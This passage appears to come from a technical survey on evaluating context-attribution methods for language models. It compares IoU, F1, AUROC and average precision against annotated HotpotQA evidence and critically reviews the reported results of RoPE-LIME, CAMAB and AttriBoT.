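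For the same reason, the formula cannot convert a published mean F1 into a mean IoU. On HotpotQA questions with 9 to 11 sentences, Picov and Goru report a mean F1 of 0.455. The formula gives 0.294, but their mean IoU was 0.355. On questions with six to eight sentences, one of their sampling settings had a mean F1 of 0.535 and a mean IoU of 0.424, while another had 0.529 and 0.431. The two measures therefore rank these settings in opposite orders, though the differences are too small to show that either setting is better.

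### ERASER's IOU-F1

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each label. It also proposed a similarly named score, IOU-F1, which compares spans (continuous stretches of text) rather than sets of sources. For a predicted span and a gold span, the evaluator divides the number of tokens in both by the number in either. The prediction counts as a match if this ratio is above 0.5 for any gold span. The evaluator then calculates F1 from the number of matches.

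Suppose the gold span is s4, "Marta Ruiz was born in Lima, Peru", and each word is one token. The prediction "was born in Lima, Peru" covers five of the seven words, so its IoU is 0.71 and it counts as a full match. The prediction "Lima, Peru" covers two of the seven, so its IoU is 0.29 and it does not count as a match. If each is the only prediction, IOU-F1 is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. DeYoung and colleagues also recommend calculating F1 over individual words, which gives 0.83 in the first case and 0.44 in the second.

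IOU-F1 and token-level F1 can differ widely. On film reviews, one model in *ERASER* had an IOU-F1 of 0.012 and a token-level F1 of 0.322, probably because it selected scattered words instead of continuous phrases. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a model that selected whole sentences had an IOU-F1 of 0.835 and a token-level F1 of 0.812.

If every predicted and gold span is one whole sentence, IOU-F1 reduces to ordinary F1 over sentences. In the film example it would be 0.5, whereas the IoU of the two sets is 1/3, so labelling both "IoU" in a table would mix different quantities. Merging neighbouring sentences into one span can also change the result. If a method selects s3 and s4 and the evaluator joins them, the predicted span has 16 words, of which seven are gold. The IoU is then 0.44, which is too low for the method to get credit for finding s4.

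Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) include IOU-F1 and token-level F1 in EvalxNLP, a software library for testing explanations, and class both as measures of plausibility.

### Choosing how many sources to select

The simplest selection rule takes the k highest-scoring sources, with the same k for every question. It is easy to reproduce, but it limits the possible score when k differs from the number of gold sources. The HotpotQA question about Malfunkshun has five gold sentences, so a method that selects two cannot get an F1 above 4/7, or 0.57, even if both are gold. Selecting five sentences when two are gold has the same limit. DeYoung and colleagues choose k for each dataset from the average length of the text annotators marked, but they use this rule when removing text from the input, not when measuring agreement.

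Another rule selects every source with a score above a threshold. In the film example, a threshold of 0.3 selects only s4, which gives perfect precision and a recall of 1/2. A threshold of 0.04 selects s4, s6, s3 and s1, which gives perfect recall and a precision of 1/2. F1 is 0.67 in both cases, compared with 0.5 for a threshold of 0.15, even though the scores are the same. Anyone who tries several thresholds should therefore choose one using a separate set of questions.

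A threshold lets the number of selected sources vary from question to question, but it requires scores on a common scale. ContextCite's highest score was 7.96 for the King Crimson question and 0.039 for the Robert Askin question. A threshold of 1 would select at least four sentences for the first question and none for the second. Selecting none gives an F1 of zero, even if the answer came from the model's training. Picov and Goru rescale each question's scores to add up to 1, so the scores depend on the context's length. The average score is 0.33 in a context of three sentences and 0.02 in a context of 41.

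A researcher can also set k to the number of gold sources in each question. S and G are then the same size, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of gold sources found. This removes the limit that a fixed k imposes, but it gives the method a number that a user of the explanation would not know. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of knowing this number on 200 HotpotQA questions. Their method, CAMAB, uses the results of earlier masks to choose later ones. Its F1 was 0.607 when they selected two sentences for every question and 0.616 when they selected the gold number. The difference is probably small because many HotpotQA questions have exactly two gold sentences. It could be larger on MuSiQue, where the number of gold paragraphs varies more.

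Picov and Goru do not state their selection rule, but it can be partly inferred from their averages. Their shortest contexts have two or three sentences, and the best setting on these 96 questions had a mean F1 of 0.927 and a mean IoU of 0.903. The method would get these means if it selected two sentences per question and found both gold sentences on 82 questions and one of two on the other 14. The reported standard deviations, 0.177 for F1 and 0.237 for IoU, fit the same pattern. These results are consistent with always selecting two sentences or with selecting as many sentences as there are gold sentences. The two rules would give different results on questions with more than two gold sentences.

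### AUROC and average precision

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With M sources, of which g are gold, it compares every gold source with every non-gold source:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{g(M-g)} \sum_{i \in G}\ \sum_{j \notin G} \Big( \mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j] \Big)$$

Here aᵢ is the attribution score of source i, and **1**[ ] is 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The film example has 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The birthplace sentence s4 outscores all four non-gold sentences, and s1 outscores two of them, so AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

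The area under the ROC curve gives the same answer. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as a threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The false positive rate is the share of non-gold sources that score above the threshold. Including s4 raises recall to 0.5. Including s6 and s3 then raises the false positive rate to 0.5, and including s1 raises recall to 1. The area is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

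Average precision also uses the whole ranking but depends more heavily on the top of it. For each gold source, the researcher takes the precision of a selection that stops at that source, then averages these values:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{g} \sum_{i \in G} \frac{\text{number of gold sources at rank } r_i \text{ or higher up}}{r_i}$$

where rᵢ is the rank of source i. In the film example, s4 has rank 1 and a precision of 1/1, while s1 has rank 4 and a precision of 2/4. The average is 0.75, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence.

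Average precision summarises the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, note that joining the points of this curve with straight lines is incorrect, and that many software tools lack the proper interpolation. For a question with two gold sentences, recall rises at only two points, so different software can give noticeably different areas for the same scores.

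### What random scores achieve

An F1 of 0.6 may be good or bad depending on the number of sources. Suppose g of M sources are gold and a method selects g sources at random. Each selected source has a g/M chance of being gold, so the expected number of gold sources in the selection is g × g/M. F1 is that number divided by g, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{g}{M}$$

Chance IoU has to be calculated from the possible selections because the conversion formula does not apply to averages. When two of three sentences are gold, there are three possible pairs to select. One is the gold pair, which has an IoU of 1. The other two each share one sentence with the gold pair, so each has an IoU of 1/3. The mean is 5/9, or about 0.56.

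Average precision also has a chance level that depends on length. For a random order of the sources, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{M}\left[H_M + \frac{g-1}{M-1}\,(M - H_M)\right], \qquad H_M = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{M}$$

The table gives the chance levels for contexts with two gold sentences, assuming that the method selects two.

| Sentences | F1 | IoU | Average precision | AUROC |
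|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 41 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier give the chance level of AUPRC as the share of positives, which would be 0.05 for the longest context in the table. This is accurate for datasets with thousands of items, but in a short list a random ranking often places a gold sentence near the top. In Pan and colleagues' test on contexts of up to 40 sentences, random scores had an average precision of 0.162 and an F1 of 0.071.

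F1 also falls in longer contexts for methods that do better than chance. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a classifier that finds 60% of the positives and wrongly selects 40% of the negatives. Its F1 is 0.6 with ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.43 with five positives and 15 negatives. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also shows F1 falling as positives become rarer. A method could therefore have a lower F1 on long contexts even if it separated gold from non-gold sentences just as well.

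One common correction divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. An F1 of 0.90 with three sentences becomes (0.90 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or 0.70. An F1 of 0.75 with 11 sentences becomes 0.69, so the two results are about equally far above chance, though still not fully comparable. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tried this correction on AUPRC, along with subtracting the chance level and dividing by it, in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024). The corrected values still changed with the share of positives, and by different amounts for good and poor classifiers.

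The highest realistic score may also be below 1, because people disagree about which text counts as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, token by token, and found an average F1 of 0.871 on FEVER but only 0.617 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. On a dataset like BoolQ, a method with an F1 of 0.6 would match the majority about as well as a single annotator does.

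### Whether AUROC flatters long contexts

Suppose a context has 40 sentences, and a method ranks the two gold ones fourth and fifth. Each gold sentence outscores 35 of the 38 non-gold sentences, so AUROC is 70/76, or 0.92. F1 for the top two sentences is 0 because neither is gold. Average precision is (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or 0.325. A reader shown only the top three sentences would find nothing that supports the answer, even though AUROC is close to 1.

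Similar results are common when positives are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, gives a simulated example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in AUROC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that AUROC can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives. They simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, but one ranked many more positives at the very top and had a higher AUPRC. At one point on the weaker classifier's ROC curve, it had found 500 of 1,000 positives and wrongly selected 16% of the negatives. About 75% of its selections were correct when there were 1,000 negatives, but only about 25% were correct when there were 10,000, even though the ROC curve looked the same.

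Richardson and colleagues reply that AUROC is supposed to be stable. They simulated three classifiers on datasets of 10,000 items in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Each classifier's AUROC stayed constant across the datasets, while its AUPRC changed drastically. On their account, AUROC describes how well a classifier separates positives from negatives, and precision describes how well it would do on data with one particular mix of the two. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly argues that AUPRC tends to be lower on imbalanced data because it measures something different, and that this does not mean AUROC overestimates performance.

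The argument also holds for the film example. If the gold sentences were ranked fourth and fifth in a context of six sentences, AUROC would be 2/8, or 0.25. Average precision would still be 0.325, because it depends only on the ranks of the gold sentences. That is well below the chance level of 0.53 for six sentences but well above the chance level of 0.13 for 40. Ranking two gold sentences fourth and fifth out of 40 is a good result, and AUROC shows this more clearly than average precision does.

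The stability in Richardson and colleagues' simulation, however, depends on the assumption that the negatives' scores come from the same distribution regardless of how many negatives there are. Adding sentences to a real context can change how closely the non-gold sentences resemble the gold ones, and it gives a masking method more coefficients to estimate from the same number of masks. AUROC can therefore vary with context length, even though its chance level does not.

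*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by how much each metric improves when a ranking mistake is corrected. Swapping a positive with the negative directly above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. For example, suppose two of 40 sentences are gold and they are ranked 4 and 20. Moving the higher one up to rank 3 adds 0.013 to AUROC and 0.042 to average precision. Moving the lower one up to rank 19 also adds 0.013 to AUROC but only 0.003 to average precision.

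McDermott and colleagues conclude that rare positives alone are not a reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed otherwise, 167 without citing a source. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use the scores, and AUPRC for information retrieval, where false positives near the top of the ranking do the most harm. Masking explanations usually highlight a few sentences for a reader, which is close to information retrieval, so average precision or top-k F1 is probably a better measure of their usefulness. AUROC is still better for comparing contexts of different lengths, since its chance level is always 0.5.

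Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise called partial AUROC, which uses only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is low, for example up to 0.1. They rescale the area so that random scores still give 0.5. For the context of 40 sentences, this part of the curve covers fewer than four non-gold sentences, and the rescaled value is 0.58, compared with 0.92 for the full curve. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, the drawback is that partial AUROC can no longer be interpreted simply as the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative.

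### Ties, signs and questions without a comparison

Lasso can set several sources' scores to 0 in ContextCite, which creates ties. Suppose s4 scores 0.50 and the other five film sentences all score 0. With ties counted as half, s4 ranks above all four negatives and s1 ties with all four, so AUROC is again (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe two other treatments: placing the positives first within a tie, which would give an AUROC of 1 here, and placing the negatives first, which would give 0.5. They report that plotting tools normally use either the average or the version with negatives first, so researchers need to state which one they used.

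Selecting the top two sentences is less well defined, because five sentences are tied for second place. Software that picks the earliest tied sentence would choose s1 and report an F1 of 1, while software that picks the last would choose s6 and report 0.5. Breaking ties at random gives 0.6 on average, since s1 is chosen one time in five. Picking the earliest could favour Lasso-based methods on any dataset where gold sentences tend to come early, because these methods produce the most ties. Selecting only sources with nonzero scores avoids these ties, but the number of sources selected then varies between questions.

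Ranking by absolute scores also changes the result. In the earlier example, s4 and s1 had the highest scores and s6 had a large negative one. The signed ranking gives an F1 and an AUROC of 1. Ranking by absolute value puts s6 ahead of s1, which lowers F1 to 0.5, IoU to 1/3 and AUROC to 7/8.

Picov and Goru have a reason to rank sentences by absolute coefficients. Their target quantity measures how much the stand-in model's support for the answer changes when text is missing. Keeping an important sentence reduces that change, so the sentence gets a negative coefficient, and ranking by signed coefficients would put the most important sentences last. Reversing every sign would also fix this, and unlike taking absolute values, it would preserve the distinction between sentences that reduce the change and sentences that increase it.

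AUROC is undefined when every source is gold, because with no non-gold sources its formula divides by zero. This can happen when a context has only two sentences and both are gold. F1 is still defined, but if k equals the number of gold sentences, every method, even a random one, selects both sentences and scores 1. Dropping these questions only from AUROC would mean averaging AUROC and F1 over different sets of questions, so it is cleaner to drop them from every measure and report how many were dropped. Picov and Goru include two-sentence contexts in their shortest group and do not state how they handle this case.

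### Averaging over questions

Researchers usually calculate each measure separately for each question and then take the mean, so every question counts equally. They can also pool the sources from all questions and calculate the measure once. Pooled F1 gives more weight to questions with more gold evidence. Suppose one question has five gold sentences and another has two. A method selects five sentences for the first question, one of which is gold, and only the two gold sentences for the second. Its F1 scores are 0.2 and 1, with a mean of 0.6, but its pooled F1 is 3/7, or about 0.43.

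Pooling can distort AUROC more seriously, because the pooled AUROC compares scores from different questions. Suppose the gold sentences for one question score 8 and 5, and its four non-gold sentences score between 1 and 3. For another question, the gold sentences score 0.04 and 0.03, and its four non-gold sentences score 0.01 or less. Each question has an AUROC of 1. After pooling, the second question's gold sentences score below the first question's non-gold sentences, and AUROC falls to 24/32, or 0.75.

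Pooling can also make a useless method look good. Suppose a method gives every sentence in a context the same score and, as in Picov and Goru's procedure, the scores add up to 1. Each sentence then scores 1/3 in a context of three sentences and 1/41 in a context of 41. All the scores within a context are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 on each question. But two of the three sentences in the short context are gold, compared with two of the 41 in the long one, so sentences with the higher score are more likely to be gold when the two questions are pooled. The pooled AUROC is 118/160, or 0.74.

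McDermott and colleagues report that when a dataset combines groups with different shares of positives, choosing a model by its AUPRC tends to favour improvements in the group with the higher share. They simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%. In one version of the simulation, repeatedly making changes that raised the overall AUPRC reduced the AUROC of the 1% group. If short contexts have a higher share of positives than long ones, AUPRC calculated on pooled attribution scores could similarly favour improvements on short contexts. Calculating average precision within each question avoids this.

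### Bootstrap intervals

A mean over questions also needs an interval that shows how much it might change with a different sample of questions. Overlap scores take only a few values. With two gold and two selected sentences, for example, IoU can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. The bootstrap is convenient here because it doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. For a test with 200 questions, it works as follows:

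1. Calculate the measure for each question.
2. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing the same question to appear more than once.
3. Take the mean over the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

The researcher has to draw whole questions rather than individual sentences, because the scores of sentences in the same context depend on one another. Treating 200 questions with 40 sentences each as 8,000 independent results would usually make the interval too narrow. To compare two methods, the researcher should draw the same questions for both and calculate the interval for the difference between their means. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for both methods.

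A mean IoU calculated from few questions can have a wide confidence interval. In Picov and Goru's group of longest contexts, those with 12 or more sentences, there are only 24 questions, with a mean IoU of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.393. The standard error is 0.393/√24, or about 0.08, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.79.

That interval does not account for the choice of settings. Picov and Goru tried up to 18 sampling settings on each group and reported the best one, and the best of many noisy results tends to be too high. Resampling the questions for the winning setting alone does not correct this bias. They could have removed it by choosing the setting on half of the questions and measuring IoU on the other half, but with 24 questions, that would leave only 12 for the final score.

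## Results of scoring attributions against annotated evidence

Picov and Goru report IoU, F1 and AUROC for one masking method, RoPE-LIME, on two datasets, with enough detail for a reader to check much of the arithmetic. RoPE-LIME is meant to explain a closed model's answer without querying that model again. They have gpt-4o-mini write an answer once, then use Qwen-8B, a smaller open model, in its place to measure how well the answer fits each altered input.

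### How RoPE-LIME produces its scores

RoPE-LIME fits a weighted linear surrogate, as LIME does, but it changes the weights, the target quantity and the choice of masks.

The weights depend on how far each altered input is from the original. To measure this distance, RoPE-LIME uses the stand-in's rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its internal representation. Each pair has a length and an angle. The method represents a whole sentence by the average length and average angle of every pair, and compares two sentences x and y by

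$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k (\bar r_{xk} - \bar r_{yk})^2 + \sum_k (\bar\theta_{xk} - \bar\theta_{yk})^2}$$

It then applies a relaxed form of the Word Mover's Distance, in which each piece of one text moves to its nearest counterpart in the other, even if other pieces have already moved there. This is faster to compute than the full distance. A mask at distance d gets the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where σ is the median distance over all the masks, so a mask at the median distance always has a weight of 0.37.

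Picov and Goru expect this distance to be more stable than older ones when masking shifts the remaining text. They don't test the distance separately, so its effect on the results is unknown. The formula also subtracts angles as if they were ordinary numbers, so it treats 179° and −179° as 358° apart, although they are only 2° apart on a circle.

The target quantity is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

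$$\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_j) = \sum_v P_0(v) \log \frac{P_0(v)}{P_j(v)}$$

P₀ is the stand-in's distribution over possible tokens v with the full input, and P_j is its distribution under mask j. The paper's own formula uses two losses, which are single numbers, instead of these distributions. The software presumably compares the distributions from which those losses are computed.

A KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose that, with all six film sentences, the stand-in gives "Peru" a probability of 0.8 and one other answer 0.2. Hiding s6, the composer's birthplace, might raise "Peru" to 0.95, while hiding s1, the director's name, might lower it to 0.55. The divergence is 0.14 in both cases. RoPE-LIME would therefore score a sentence that counted against the answer about as highly as one that supported it. Its final scores are the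 absolute values of the surrogate's coefficients, rescaled to add up to 1.

The masks come from a scheme called Sparse-K. Each mask keeps about k sentences, and the number of masks is

$$N = c \cdot \log k$$

Picov and Goru set k to √M, 2√M or 4√M, where M is the number of sentences, and try six formulas for c. Most of their best settings have c equal to M, which makes the number of masks grow faster than the number of sentences. They describe the growth as logarithmic, in contrast to the linear growth of leave-one-out, which would be true if c were fixed. With c = M, k = 2√M and natural logarithms, 11 sentences need about 21 masks and 44 sentences need about 114, compared with 11 and 44 for leave-one-out.

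### Fifty hand-labelled questions

The first test compares RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which regenerates the answer under each mask and measures how far the new text is from the original. Picov and Goru labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 questions from the miscellaneous category of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both methods used 60 masks per question, without Sparse-K.

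| Method | IoU | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE-LIME, with Qwen-8B | 0.364 | 0.508 | 0.563 |
| gSMILE, with gpt-4o-mini | 0.248 | 0.368 | 0.431 |

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the difference in F1 is 0.14 and the reported standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.04. But the two methods differ in their target quantities and distances as well as in the models they query, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of replacing the closed model, although Picov and Goru describe it as measuring that effect.

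gSMILE's AUROC is also clearly below 0.5, meaning that it tended to rank the labelled words below the others. One possible reason is a reversed sign. Influential words get negative coefficients in gSMILE, so they would come last if the comparison ranked words by signed coefficients. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.569, almost the same as RoPE-LIME's. It is also possible that the model responds to words that people don't consider important, in which case gSMILE's low score would say little about its faithfulness.

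The two rows may also use different cutoffs. If a method selects five words and five are labelled, F1 can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. gSMILE's median F1 of 0.4 and median IoU of 0.25 fit this, but RoPE-LIME's medians of 0.5 and 0.333 do not. With 50 questions, the median is the average of the two middle values. F1 values of 0.4 and 0.6 would average 0.5, but the corresponding IoU values would average 0.339. The two middle questions must therefore each have had an F1 of 0.5, which is impossible with five selected and five labelled words. A different number of words on some questions would change the score expected by chance, and therefore how to interpret the gap between the two methods.

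Even a clean comparison would measure only plausibility, because the labels record which words Picov and Goru considered influential. The absolute plausibility scores are also modest. Picking five words at random from a 12-word question gives an expected F1 of 0.42.

### HotpotQA results by sentence count

For HotpotQA, the sources are sentences and the gold labels are the dataset's supporting facts. Picov and Goru divided the questions into five groups by the number of sentences in the context and compared Sparse-K masks with leave-one-out masks. The chance levels below assume two gold sentences and two selected sentences. Each range runs from the longest context in the group to the shortest.

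| Sentences | Questions | F1, Sparse-K | F1, leave-one-out | F1, chance | AUROC, Sparse-K | AUROC, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.67–1.00 | 0.891 | 0.772 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.652 | 0.476 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.653 | 0.466 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.25–0.33 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.455 | 0.272 | 0.18–0.22 | 0.622 | 0.498 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.694 | 0.298 | at most 0.17 | 0.815 | 0.566 |

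IoU follows the same pattern:

| Sentences | Sparse-K | Leave-one-out | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.903 | 0.797 | 0.56–1.00 |
| 4–5 | 0.561 | 0.386 | 0.30–0.39 |
| 6–8 | 0.445 | 0.212 | 0.18–0.24 |
| 9–11 | 0.355 | 0.193 | 0.13–0.16 |
| 12 or more | 0.632 | 0.246 | at most 0.12 |

The F1 of 0.927 for the shortest contexts is much less impressive than it looks, because random selection would score at least 0.67. A lower chance level also accounts for much of the fall in F1 from 0.652 to 0.455 across the next three groups, since AUROC, whose chance level stays at 0.5, falls only from 0.653 to 0.622. In these groups, a random gold sentence outscores a random non-gold one less than two thirds of the time, so the method finds some of the evidence but misses a lot of it.

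Sparse-K beats leave-one-out in every group. With 9 to 11 sentences, the difference in F1 is 0.183, more than four times its standard error. Some of the advantage may come from extra queries. A literal reading of the formula for N gives about 7 masks for 5 sentences, 19 for 8, 21 for 11 and 35 for 13 at the best settings, while leave-one-out uses one per sentence. The shortest group is the only one where Sparse-K uses no more masks than leave-one-out.

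Leave-one-out ranks gold sentences no better than chance in the three middle groups, and slightly worse in the group with 6 to 8 sentences. This is strange, because if Qwen-8B's answers depended on both gold sentences, removing either one should change its support for the answer more than removing filler does. Qwen-8B may be able to answer many of the questions without the gold sentences, in which case most removals would have little effect and small accidental changes would decide the ranking.

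Another possibility is that the surrogate was fitted without an intercept. The paper's formula has none, although the text mentions one and leaves it out of the scores. Suppose that hiding s4 in the film example produces a change of 1.0, hiding s1 produces 0.2, and hiding any other sentence produces 0. Without an intercept, the coefficients of the kept sentences must add up to the measured change under every mask. The only solution for the six leave-one-out masks is −0.76 for s4, 0.04 for s1 and 0.24 for each of the other four.

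s1 now ranks last by absolute value, even though hiding it had the second-largest effect. AUROC and F1 are both 0.5. If the fit had an intercept and included the full context, s4 would rank first and s1 second. A missing intercept could distort the Sparse-K scores too, so it would be worth checking whether the software fits one before concluding that leave-one-out is a poor method.

### Which contexts and settings the results cover

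Picov and Goru say they selected every example with exactly ten retrieved documents, which gave 989 questions. The five groups contain 418 questions in total. They aimed for about 100 questions per group, so a cap on group size may explain most of the difference, but they don't describe how they chose which questions to keep.

The sentence counts are harder to explain. A context with all ten paragraphs has at least ten sentences, so it could not belong to any of the three shortest groups. Full HotpotQA contexts average about 41 sentences. They must have been shortened for the evaluation, but the revised version of the paper doesn't explain how.

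The counts would make sense if only the two gold paragraphs remained, since these have about eight sentences on average. The test would then be to tell marked sentences from unmarked ones within two relevant paragraphs, with no distractors. That is a different task from finding two sentences among 41, and might be harder or easier. Either way, results on contexts this short can't support the paper's conclusion that the method scales to long contexts.

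Choosing the best sampling setting on the same questions used for the reported scores probably inflated those scores only slightly in the groups of about 100 questions, where the top three settings have nearly the same F1. For example, the top three F1 scores are 0.455, 0.455 and 0.448 in the group with 9 to 11 sentences.

Many of the 18 settings are also duplicates in short contexts. Four of the six formulas for c are M, min(M, 4k), min(M, 8k) and min(M, 16k), and all four equal M in any context of up to 16 sentences because k is at least √M. The three best settings for contexts of 4 or 5 sentences are duplicates of this kind. Their F1 scores were 0.652, 0.650 and 0.648, so drawing new masks changed the average little.

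The result for the longest contexts is hard to believe. The winning setting, with k = 4√M and c = min(M, 4k), has an F1 of 0.694. Three other settings have the same k and, in contexts of up to 256 sentences, the same number of masks. None of them reached the top three, so they scored no higher than the third-place F1 of 0.399. A gap of about 0.3 between identical settings is far larger than the gaps between duplicates in the other groups, even allowing for a sample of only 24 questions. Perhaps the settings differed in a way that the paper doesn't describe, or some of them were never run on this group. Until someone repeats the test, the rise in agreement for the longest contexts should carry little weight.

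Picov and Goru also score every explanation against the supporting facts, whether or not the answer was correct. They say this is deliberate, because they want to measure attribution accuracy rather than answer accuracy. Accurate explanations of wrong answers could therefore lose points.

### Choosing masks as the results come in

Pan and colleagues ran their annotation test on 200 questions from HotpotQA's validation data. Each context included the distractor paragraphs and had at least one gold sentence and no more than 40 sentences in total. Llama-3.1-8B both wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities.

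The CAMAB method treats the choice of masks as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play costs money, so the gambler has to balance learning about new machines against playing those that have paid well. In CAMAB, each sentence is a machine, each query is a play, and the payout is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens.

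CAMAB starts with the belief that each sentence's effect is probably near zero, expressed as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw one random value for each sentence's effect from the current belief.
2. Keep the sentences whose drawn values are positive and hide the others.
3. Query the model and record the payout.
4. Update the belief with the new result.

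At first, each sentence has an even chance of being kept. Later masks tend to keep the sentences that have raised the answer's probability, along with some whose effects are still uncertain. After 40 queries, each sentence's attribution score is the mean of the belief about its effect. For a given set of masks, this mean equals the coefficient from a ridge regression with a small penalty, so CAMAB differs from LIME mainly in how it chooses masks.

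Pan and colleagues compared it with Kernel SHAP at the same budget and with random scores. Precision at 1 is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring sentence was annotated as evidence.

| Measure | CAMAB | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.055 |
| F1, top two sentences | 0.607 | 0.511 | 0.058 |
| F1, as many sentences as are gold | 0.616 | 0.513 | 0.071 |
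| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.806 | 0.516 |
| Average precision | 0.688 | 0.598 | 0.162 |

Both methods agree with the annotations far more than random scores do. The top-scoring sentence was in the annotated evidence on 156 of 200 questions for CAMAB and 136 for SHAP, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, a 95% interval for this difference would run from about 1 to 19 points. The interval might be narrower because both methods explained the same questions, but Pan and colleagues don't report an interval.

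If nearly all the questions have two gold sentences, F1 is the share of the top two sentences that are gold. CAMAB's F1 of 0.607 and precision at 1 of 0.780 would then imply that its second choice was gold only about 43% of the time. For SHAP, the figure is about 34%. Both methods usually find one piece of the evidence but miss the other more often than not.

That could be a fault in the explanations or an accurate description of the model. If Llama-3.1-8B already knew one of the two facts, or could answer without it, a faithful method should find only one gold sentence. Pan and colleagues did not check that the model needed each gold sentence to answer, so the scores can't distinguish a faulty explanation from an accurate one.

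The comparison with SHAP depends heavily on the number of queries. For contexts of up to 40 sentences, 40 masks are barely enough to estimate one coefficient per sentence. CAMAB's starting belief pulls poorly measured effects towards zero, which should help when measurements are scarce. Pan and colleagues report scores against the annotations only for 40 queries, and they acknowledge that SHAP and ContextCite may give more plausible attributions when queries are plentiful.

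The test omitted leave-one-out, a natural baseline that fits roughly the same query budget when there are at most 40 sentences. It also omitted ContextCite, which appears in the study's other tests. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that choosing masks adaptively gave better agreement with the annotations than Kernel SHAP when queries were scarce.

Pan and colleagues suggest that CAMAB can detect sentences that act together, even though its surrogate is linear. In their example, the question is "Are both Dictyosperma and Huernia described as a genus?" and two of the 11 sentences are gold. After 200 rounds, the two gold sentences had the highest scores. The estimates for two sentences about Huernia had a correlation of 0.18, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a sign that one can substitute for the other.

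The update rule gives less support to this interpretation than they suggest. The correlations come from a matrix B, updated after each mask by

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, x_t x_t^{\top}$$

where x_t is the mask with an extra 1 for the intercept, and σ² is the assumed variance of the measurement noise. The measured log-probability doesn't appear in the formula. It affects B only indirectly, by changing which masks come next. A positive correlation between two estimates can arise simply because the masks often kept one sentence without the other. Detecting whether an answer needs both sentences would require adding a term for the pair to the surrogate.

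### Agreement when a smaller model supplies the scores

*AttriBoT* can help show how much agreement with annotations depends on the model used to compute the scores. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the researchers computed exact leave-one-out scores for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, then repeated the scoring with faster approximations, some of which used smaller models. They compared both the exact and approximate scores with the annotated sentences using mean average precision, which is the average precision for each question, averaged over all questions.

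The fast approximations sped up attribution about 300 times, with a 10% drop in mean average precision. It is unclear from the text whether the drop is 10% of the original score or ten percentage points, but the loss is small either way. If exact leave-one-out scored 0.70, for example, the approximation would score 0.63 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

*AttriBoT* presents this as an additional benefit of the approximations, and it is one for a user who only wants supporting sentences. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the 70B model used, because the approximations lost more agreement with that model's exact scores than with the annotations. A researcher who measured only agreement with the annotations would therefore underestimate how much the explanation of the 70B model had changed.

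A more favourable reading is that the large and small models both rely on the gold sentences, in which case a small model's scores would match the annotations for the right reason. The high correlations between the Llama models' leave-one-out scores support this. Agreement with the annotations adds little to that evidence, since a small model could also match them on questions that the large model answered from what it learned in training.

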